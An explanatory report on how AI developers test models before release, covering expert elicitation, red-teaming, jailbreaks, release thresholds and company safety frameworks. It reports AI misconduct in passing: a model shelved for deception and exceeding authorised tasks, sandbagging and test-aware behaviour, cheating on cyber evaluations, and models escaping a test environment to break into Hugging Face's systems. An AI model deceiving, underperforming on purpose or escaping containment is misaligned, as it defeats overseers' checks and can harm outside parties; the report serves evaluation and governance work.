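# Public challenges, expert elicitation and red-teaming before an AI model is released: what each tells the people who decide

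## The release decision and the evidence that feeds it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon build general-purpose AI models and offer them to customers through an app or an interface that other software can call. The release decision is the company's choice, before launch, of whether to release a new model and on what terms. The people who make it want to know whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it might cause harm that nobody asked for, and whether its safeguards work. They can't get these answers by inspecting the model, because it is a very large set of numbers adjusted by training. Developers find out what it can do mostly by trying it.

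Developers usually make the release decision internally. Under Amazon's framework for its most capable models, the testing team reports any result above a danger threshold to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Senior leaders then approve the protections and review the tests of them "as part of a go/no-go decision". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such documents, gives Amazon 10% on whether designated people can advise and challenge management about risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Outsiders mostly get the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and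 safeguards.

### The options

"Go/no-go" makes the choice sound binary. In practice a developer has about five options.

A full release opens the model to anyone who accepts the terms of use. In its most far-reaching form, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and cannot take them back afterwards.

The next step down is to release the model with stronger safeguards. These are measures that keep people from misusing a capability, such as trained refusals, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), account monitoring and limits on access. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies did this in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help novices develop a biological weapon.

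A developer can also release the model only to vetted users at first and give more people access later. Fewer people can then use it to do harm, and the developer can still change its plans if something goes wrong.

Then there is delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company had held its Mythos model back for four months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. In November Anthropic put off further launches. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), described a pause on the general release of new advanced models. The account from Business Today, in *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (2026), is narrower: the hold covers some frontier models, and lasts until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse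 reach a higher standard. (Anthropic also moved early training of its next model from November to January. That is a decision about development, and a developer can take it with no finished model to test.)

The last option is not to release the model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned launch in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope. Outsiders may be unable to tell for months whether a model has been shelved or only delayed.

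The companies that added safeguards in 2025 were worried about what their models could do. Anthropic's November hold concerned the protections around its models, and OpenAI shelved Astra because of how it behaved when nobody was attacking it. A developer needs a separate test for each of these concerns, and often has to run it on a separate version of the model.

### What there is to test, and on which version

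Take a harmless example. A company sells schools an AI tutor that comments on pupils' essays and must not write them.

Capability is what a model can do when it is not refusing and has suitable tools and effort behind it, such as whether the tutor could write an essay that earns a good mark. Teachers who tested this on the tutor as sold would get refusals, and might mistake these for an inability to write essays. Developers therefore make a helpful-only model, a test version without refusals or other safeguards (some evaluators call it "railfree"). The teachers give that version the reading list, let it redraft, and mark its best attempt.

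Low scores in real evaluations can also understate what a model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that guardrails on a launched product can hide how capable the model is, and that usage limits can leave testers with too few answers for sound statistics. Developers who belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, check low scores because, according to the Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, these may come from refusal or deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging") as well as from real inability.

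Capabilities that no customer can reach are still worth measuring, because safeguards fail and attackers can then use those capabilities. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer that reports results only with the safeguards on can make a system look less dangerous than it would be once somebody found a way round them. How much a capability matters also depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the resources they already have. For the tutor, the comparison would be between pupils who have it and pupils who have only a library and a search engine.

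A pupil might ask an AI tutor for comments on one paragraph and get back the whole essay, rewritten, without anyone having attacked the model. This is an example of propensity, what a model tends to do of its own accord in a given setting. To study it, testers want the trained model that will ship, with the instructions and tools it will have at launch. A helpful-only model is unsuitable because the training that removes refusals may change other habits too. If an outer filter deletes finished essays, testers switch it off so that it doesn't hide the habit, but they leave the model itself unchanged. They also have to worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A tutor that oversteps only outside tests would pass. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real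 use.

The remaining case is the pupil who will work hard to get an essay out of the model. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developers put in place "and how they test them". A jailbreak is a method that gets a protected model to answer a request it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on all, or nearly all, of a set of forbidden requests. To learn whether a pupil could find one, testers attack the launch configuration with every protection running, because the pupil will face those same protections.

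If the attack fails, though, they do not know which layer stopped it. The trained refusals may have failed at once, leaving a single filter to block the attack. So testers also attack the tutor with some safeguards off, first with the filter disabled and the refusals in place, then the other way round. Developers usually want independent layers, so that others hold when one fails, and a test of the whole stack cannot show whether the layers are independent.

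Results on safeguards mean little without results on capability. A tutor whose filter fails to block requests for essays is a much bigger problem for a school if the essays are excellent than if they are dreadful. *Red-teaming*, an essay by a practitioner, explains that one exercise can test both whether the safeguards trigger and, if attackers get past them, whether the model has accurate dangerous knowledge to give. But the answers attackers get from a protected model may not be the best it can produce, so the exercise is a poor substitute for a proper capability test.

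Every finding needs to be labelled with the model version it came from. Models can change a good deal in the last weeks before launch, so a result from an early version may not apply to the one that is released.

### Who does the testing

Expert elicitation is work by subject experts to bring out the most dangerous help or behaviour a model can produce, and to judge how serious it is. A virologist can tell a working protocol from a plausible-looking one, which most attackers of AI systems cannot. (The phrase has an older meaning, the formal polling of experts for probabilities. That is a different exercise.)

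In red-teaming, people or software deliberately attack a model or its safeguards to find failures before an adversary does. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a Prussian tabletop game of 1812 in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy.

In public elicitation, a broad, mostly unselected group of people tries to get a model to behave harmfully, through open challenges, bounties or everyday use. The best-known early event took place at the hacker conference DEF CON, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Majumdar and colleagues call it the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

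A public demonstration is an example of a model doing something harmful, published to convince an audience. The example may be genuine, but because someone chose it, it does not show how often the model does this.

| | Who tests | Usual access | What the decision-makers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert elicitation | Specialists in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and the like | Ideally a helpful-only model, before launch | A judgement of how serious the model's help is, sometimes a measured uplift |
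| Red-teaming | Skilled attackers, or attack software | The launch configuration, or safeguards partly off | Attacks that worked, ideally with the effort each one took |
| Public elicitation | Anyone who turns up or signs up | The launch configuration or something close to it | Whatever participants submit, which is mostly successes |
| Public demonstration | A researcher, journalist or campaigner | Usually a product already on sale | One chosen example, often after release |

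The field does not use these terms consistently. The Frontier Model Forum lists "expert-led red teaming" among its methods for measuring capability, which makes it expert elicitation in the sense above, and the DEF CON event was called red-teaming but was public elicitation. Majumdar and colleagues found no consensus on the scope or structure of AI red-teaming, or on how to assess it. So readers learn very little from a statement in a system card that experts red-teamed the model. The experts may have spent a month measuring how much pathogen knowledge a helpful-only version has, or an afternoon trying to get past the finished product's refusals.

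Testers' access varies just as much. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels. Black-box access lets testers send requests and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals and the ability to train the model further on the testers' own data. White-box access lets them inspect and alter everything. Outside testers often get only black-box access. This can include a helpful-only version of the model or the option to turn off the classifiers, if the developer agrees. The developer has some reason to hesitate, because a helpful-only model would be as useful to a malicious tester as to an honest one.

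### Two early cases

The models in both of these cases are now obsolete, and testing has changed a great deal since then. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Much of the evidence in this staged release came from watching what people did with the smaller versions.

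OpenAI started recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to test GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. According to the model's system card, more than 50 experts took part, from fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and law. They tested early versions of the model and later ones whose protections were still being developed. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The center could not train the model further, and it did not have access to the version that OpenAI deployed.

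### Finding a failure and finding nothing

OpenAI's November 2019 statement about GPT-2 was a report of nothing found, which is the hardest kind of evidence to use. If one pupil gets the tutor to write a complete essay and a teacher repeats the trick the next morning, the claim that the tutor's safeguards always hold is false, even if 500 other pupils try and fail. If all 501 pupils fail, the claim may still be true, but how strongly their failure supports it depends on who they were, how long they tried and whether any of them had relevant skills.

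Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low. They say a red team's findings depend on, among other things, who is on the team, what instructions it has, how many rounds of attack it runs and whether the model has tools. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, since they usually lack the time to build new tests or rerun failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

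Even with a generous schedule, a team has to choose between breadth and depth. *Red-teaming* gives the example of a team that spends its time on one kind of cyberattack and so learns nothing about whether the model would help with a phishing site. A null result applies only to what the team tested, and statistical analysis is needed to judge how many failed attempts are enough to be reassuring.

An alarming transcript can be decisive only if the failure it records is confirmed. A complete, well-written recipe for a toxin may not work, so someone competent has to check the content, and someone else has to reproduce the failure on a known version of the model. Confirmation shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens or how much harm would follow.

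The asymmetry is also weaker for propensity. Given enough conversations, a model will do almost anything once, so a single instance of the tutor overstepping is weak evidence of how it usually behaves. A rate or a comparison is more useful. OpenAI, for example, found that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deception than the previous model.

Inconclusive test results are awkward for the people deciding whether to release a model. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 had not proved that their models could help a novice build a weapon, but they acted because they had not ruled it out. Another developer could release its model without the extra protection on the same results, because nobody had demonstrated the danger. Which of them is right depends on where the developer has set its capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which its safety framework requires stated safeguards.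 It also depends on whether the developer must show that its model is below that threshold or only that nobody has yet seen the model cross it.

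## Write down before testing what result would change the decision

A developer can settle both questions before anyone tests the model. If it waits for the results, somebody will explain almost any of them away. Suppose a red team needs nine hours to get an essay out of the AI tutor. People who want to launch will say that no pupil would spend nine hours on it, that the attackers were professionals, or that the engineers have since blocked that trick. All of this may be true, but they would probably have found equally true objections to a three-hour attack. People who want to stop the launch can likewise use one odd transcript to argue against it.

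A company can also change the rule. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included specific capability thresholds in its draft safety framework but left them out of the final version, published in August 2025. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4, which xAI had launched that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have had good reasons for the change, but the final framework had no written threshold to compare those results with.

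Governments and developers agree in principle that the rule should be written before testing. The practices in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* include setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific mitigations at each threshold, and being ready to pause if those mitigations are missing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lists conditions for halting development among the elements that developers' policies share. Written rules have also started to have legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

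### From a fear to a claim that can fail

"Pupils will cheat with the tutor" is a reasonable fear, but no test result could refute it. A testable claim specifies the people, their resources, the outcome and the model version, for example "Nobody with ten hours can get the launch version to write a whole essay that earns a pass."

The company then writes down that this would be refuted if somebody extracted an essay within ten hours, a second tester reproduced it on the same version, and a teacher who didn't know where it came from gave it a passing grade. It also commits to delaying the launch in that case until the engineers have changed the safeguards and a new group of attackers has failed for another ten hours. The group has to be new because otherwise the company could block one trick, check that it no longer works, and declare the problem fixed.

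Companies can easily forget to write down what they will do if the test doesn't run as planned. If the attackers get four hours instead of ten, nobody has tested the claim, and the company should have decided beforehand whether to launch anyway. It should also have named someone to rule on disputed findings, preferably not the person responsible for the launch date.

For propensity, the rule needs a rate, such as how often the tutor rewrites an essay unasked, and a limit that good results elsewhere cannot offset. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", and said the model did better than earlier ones on laziness. Without a fixed limit on overstepping, a company could easily have persuaded itself to accept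 more of it in return for less laziness.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, has stated in advance the four claims it will assess, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One claim is that "strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion", where subversion means covert action by a model against its developers' intentions. A single confirmed case of subversion would refute that claim. To make the claim a release rule, OpenAI would also have to state what it will do if Apollo finds such a case.

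### OpenAI's chain from category to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) first sets out which capabilities OpenAI will track. A capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in that form with the tools of 2021.

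Three areas qualify as Tracked Categories, each with two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| Tracked category | High: the model... | Critical: the model... |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle of a threat without human help |
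| Cybersecurity | automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | helps as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher would have in 2024 | fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

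OpenAI also studies five Research Categories, which have no such thresholds yet. They include sandbagging and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards.

When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it with strong security. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. For cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. When a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not contain that standard, but in April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical.

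Testing starts with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI decides beforehand what score would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. It runs the evaluations on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive".

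Expert elicitation begins in the deep dive, which may include red-teaming by human experts, consultations, and laboratory studies by outsiders. But if the automated scores stay below their thresholds, the group may stop before the deep dive. A model can then get through the capability stage without any expert having worked on it, and the assessment depends entirely on how good the automated tests are.

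The results of attacks on safeguards go into a second document, the Safeguards Report, which OpenAI compiles for models that cross a threshold. It lists the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. OpenAI's examples of evidence include how much red-teamers achieved with given resources, the results of public jailbreak bounties, and the time it takes to patch a new jailbreak, but OpenAI sets no pass mark for any of them.

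The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and can make it without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but of these bodies, only the board itself can reverse management's decision.

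No result from an expert or a red team, not even a universal jailbreak, automatically blocks an OpenAI release. The nearest thing to a forced stop is a determination that a model has reached Critical, but OpenAI bases that on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and no such result triggers it automatically. The standard for safeguards is just as open to judgment. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and ailabwatch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this phrase would fit any level of danger. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the competitor.

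### Ruling a danger out, ruling it in, and acting when neither works

The automated evaluations at the start of this chain are mostly useful for ruling out a danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 written to meet legal requirements, says that some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it.

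A quiz on the set book works this way for the tutor. Suppose a tutor that can write good essays would pass the quiz 95% of the time, and one that can't would pass 60% of the time. Before the quiz, the teachers put the chance that the tutor can write good essays at 20%. If it fails, that chance falls to about 3%, but if it passes, the chance rises only to about 28%. To rule the ability in, the teachers have to get an essay from the tutor and mark it, which is slower and needs someone who can mark essays.

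A failed quiz counts only if the tutor was neither refusing nor sandbagging. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a capability as a lower bound on what the model can do. If it suspects sandbagging, it plans either to overcome it or to replace the score with a cautious upper estimate.

As models improve, they pass all the quizzes, so these easy-to-run tests can no longer rule out a danger. Tests that could confirm one, such as laboratory trials with novices, may be unfinished or too small to be conclusive. A developer can then use precautionary classification, which means applying the safeguards for a threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has reached that threshold. OpenAI began doing this for biology in 2025.

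OpenAI did something similar with Astra in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said that its evaluations and expert assessments meant it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that this was a preliminary assessment, not yet a classification. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused work on Astra that did not meet them. On 1 September, after more testing, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Because OpenAI acted before it had proof, the stricter controls were in place more than three weeks earlier than they would otherwise have been.

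The Astra case also shows that OpenAI's 2025 framework lacks a standard for models labelled Critical. A company can accept the extra safeguards that come with a precautionary High label, but a precautionary Critical label ought to mean a halt until OpenAI has specified that standard. Some Astra training and evaluation nevertheless continued in August under the tighter controls. OpenAI may have specified a standard internally by then, but outsiders cannot check this against the framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release, with strengthened protections, two days after the classification.

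The meaning of "we cannot rule it out" also depends on what the developer thinks would have ruled it out. Unless the developer writes that down before testing, it can make this claim about one model when convenient and treat the same evidence as reassuring for the next.

### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This happened during testing, whereas OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework concentrates on release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described a rewrite already under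 way. No new version appears to have been published by late November, so the April 2025 text is still the standard for judging OpenAI's decisions.

OpenAI's practices changed faster than the document. The August post describes a rule that is close to a forced stop. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule fixes the finding, the deadline and the consequence in advance, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI has not published a rule this definite for releasing a model.

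According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. The post is less clear about who checks them, saying only that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If "may" means this review is optional, the requirement is looser than in the 2025 framework, under which every covered model's report goes to that group.

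According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded in July the preparedness team behind the process, but OpenAI says that the team remains.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 from May 2025, contained a firmer promise to pause the training of more capable models if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place. It also set a standard that a red team could show had not been met. At the third safety level, people with realistic access and resources had to be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promised to stress-test its safeguards but did not name an attack result that would stop a release.

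In Version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if its rivals carry on. But no finding about the model is now enough to force a pause, because the decision also depends on competitors' progress. Anthropic can still choose to stop, as it did with its November hold, but outsiders can't predict from the policy when it will.

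Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits it with covering a wider range of dangers than its peers, including harmful manipulation, and with considering evidence from outside the model's own tests. Red-team results would fit into its internal process for judging the "effectiveness and limitations of mitigations". But no named finding forces a stop there either. Google DeepMind ties its levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and lists safeguards that its response "may include". It scored no more than 25% on commitments to halt development, while OpenAI and Anthropic's old policy each scored 50%.

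The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must evaluate their most capable models with methods suited to the risk, such as red-teaming and studies of human uplift. They must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour as well as dangers already listed. With some exceptions, they must also bring in qualified independent evaluators.

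Signatories to the Code may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risks, restrict the model or keep it off the market. This is the clearest duty to stop discussed here, but each signatory writes and applies its own criteria for "acceptable". In the framework it published partly to meet the Code, OpenAI commits to documenting why it accepts a risk and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Decision-makers should ask for those conditions so they know which later findings should reopen the decision.

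### How the frameworks score

Researchers at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which first appeared in December 2025. They drew 65 weighted criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each one from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). Two researchers assigned the initial scores and two others reviewed them. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18% and the lowest score was 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

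All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on open-ended red-teaming to find unknown kinds of risk, and 10% means a company barely acknowledges the idea. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding them. No company scored above 10% on using red-team findings to update its account of how harm could occur, or on setting measurable targets for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. So if an attacker discovers a danger that is not on the company's list, no written rule determines what happens next.

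These scores measure what companies have promised, not what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in research it published in 2022, but got no credit for it because the practice was not in its framework. A company can also score well and still break its commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. A company gets credit for having a threshold even if it is set too high to catch anything. Rankings depend heavily on such scoring choices. Meta scores 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also counts factors such as research output, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Its score for Anthropic is based on the policy before the February rewrite.

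None of the twelve documents contains a process for open-ended red-teaming, so the near-zero scores for it are harder to attribute to the scoring method than a one-point difference between two companies. A developer can correct this omission in its own rule by deciding before testing what each kind of input will lead to. The consequences below are suggestions, and the company would have to add its own numbers.

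| Input | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support | Consequence to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated capability test | The model probably lacks the capability, if it fails an easy test with refusals off and good tools | The model is dangerous because it passed | A pass sends the model to experts, and the launch waits for their answer |
| Expert elicitation | The model can give help that specialists judge accurate and serious | Novices could make use of that help | A confirmed finding at threshold level brings in that threshold's safeguards |
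| Uplift study | People like the participants did better with the model, by roughly this much | Nobody with more time or better tools would gain more | The company names the difference that counts, and treats an unclear result as "not ruled out" |
| Red-teaming of the launch version | The safeguards can fail, at about this cost in effort | The safeguards will hold because this team failed | A universal jailbreak within the set hours holds the launch until new attackers fail for as long |
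| Propensity test | The model oversteps this often in the settings tested | It behaves the same way when it does not recognise a test | A rate above the limit delays release, whatever the model does better |
| Public elicitation | A failure exists that the company's own testers missed | Failures are rare because few people reported any | Staff try to reproduce each serious report by a deadline, and a confirmed one counts like a red-team finding |
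| Public demonstration | This failure is possible on this version | It happens often, or would cause great harm | Staff test it on the launch version, and experts judge the content before anyone cites it for or against release |
| A danger on nobody's list | The company's account of the risks is incomplete | The existing thresholds cover it | The launch waits until a named person has assessed the danger and written a new claim to test |

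## Use experts to measure what the model can do

Several of those consequences depend on a capability result, so a release rule is only as reliable as the people who measure the capability. Teachers can find out in an afternoon whether the AI tutor can write a decent essay, but a company needs people who have worked with viruses to learn whether a model could help somebody produce a dangerous one.

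### From a threat to a graded result

The testers pick a threat, list the steps somebody would have to complete, and look for the steps most people would fail. Suppose a plan has five steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 10% chance of completing the fifth. If the steps are independent, the novice succeeds about 7% of the time. A model that raises the chance of completing the fifth step to 30% triples the overall success rate to about 20%, while a model that makes one of the easy steps certain hardly changes it.

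Specialists have to identify the hard step, because it often depends on practical skills that textbooks leave out. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company consulted experts on biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism early on about its threat model and capability assessments. People with master's degrees and doctorates in biology later helped create and check its test data.

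It makes sense to pair subject experts with people who work with AI models every day. A virologist knows what a good answer looks like but may give up after one poor reply, whereas an experienced user will rephrase the question, break it up or give the model better tools. The developer can also help, since it knows the model best. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, suggestions for getting the most out of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026. SecureBio kept control of its own methods, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

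The developer then supplies a helpful-only model, and the testers give it the tools and computing budget that a determined user would have. They should refine their prompts on practice tasks and keep the real test tasks separate. Otherwise they may fit the prompts to the answers.

Evaluators set a baseline by having people attempt the same tasks as the model, and what the comparison means depends on who those people are. If the model does better than experts, it knows a great deal, but that result doesn't measure uplift, which is how much the model improves people's own performance.

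Finally, specialists grade the results blind. They get the answers from people and from the model in one unlabelled pile, with a marking scheme written beforehand, and at least two of them mark each answer before discussing it. An expert who knows that a machine wrote an answer may mark it down, or may give it too much credit for being fluent. Someone also has to read how the model reached its successes, in case it cheated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

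Decision-makers need a report of the tests that is detailed enough to judge whether the testers ran them properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that covers what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the result informed decisions.

### How a weak test makes a model look safe

Most mistakes in this procedure make the model look less capable than it is. A vague prompt, a missing tool or an early cut-off can lower a model's score but cannot raise it. This problem, usually called under-elicitation, is easy to miss because a low score can mean either that the test was too weak or that the model is harmless.

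AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a model's measured ability can depend on its budget of tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes. AISI set models hacking tasks with different token budgets and expressed the results as a time horizon, based on how long each task would take a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes such a person two hours. The best models had a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

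Long tasks need more tokens, so a token cap cuts off the hardest ones first, and those are usually the ones that matter for a danger threshold. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into The Last Ones, its simulated company network. No model AISI tested completed this task with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a developer that tests every generation with the same small budget will underestimate how much models have improved. For models from the year before AISI published these results, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

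Giving a model more tokens doesn't always improve its results. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashes. A model giving laboratory advice usually can't do that. In biology, a better-informed questioner or a specialist tool may therefore help more than a tenfold increase in tokens, although AISI didn't test this directly.

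AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks as its budget grows. The people deciding on a release can ask for the same information as a graph of results against effort. If the line was still rising when the testers stopped, a failed task shows only that the model didn't complete it with that much effort. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, the results were still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens.

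### Expert-written tests

The cheapest form of expert elicitation is a set of questions that specialists write once and developers can put to every new model. A well-known example in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 322 questions, some with images, about problems in practical virology. To get a question right, the test-taker has to pick every true statement in a list and no false ones, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%.

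GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% when SecureBio tested it in the autumn of 2026, roughly three percentage points more than September's GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio puts the expert baseline at 21.6%. The new model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a version of the test that is harder to pass using shortcuts, so its original score is less likely to have come mostly from spotting patterns in how the questions were written. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these scores, so they measure what the model knows, not what a customer could get from it.

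A score like this is good evidence that a model has specialised knowledge, but much weaker evidence that a novice could use it. Each VCT question comes with a competent description of the problem, whereas a novice in a laboratory first has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it. The human scores are another reason for caution. The experts who averaged 22% can do virology, so doing well on the test can't be necessary for doing the work. Some of their errors may also reflect reasonable disagreement with the answer key.

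The test has also become too easy for its original purpose. By April 2026, according to SecureBio, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had exceeded all the expert scores on its question-based tests. When the leading models all beat the experts, comparing them with experts no longer shows which are more worrying. Developers can still use the VCT to spot a sudden jump, or to check that a helpful-only version hasn't lost knowledge. But they can infer almost nothing from a rise from 58% to 61% about whether more people could now cause harm.

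### Simulated tasks

In a simulated task the model has to act, which often means working for hours and recovering from its own mistakes. Cybersecurity is well suited to simulated tasks because the real activity also takes place on computers. Testers can build a cyber range, an imitation network for the model to attack, and watch the whole attempt.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range that represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with help from the security company SpecterOps. AISI had built a deliberate route for the attacker into its earlier ranges, but not into this one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

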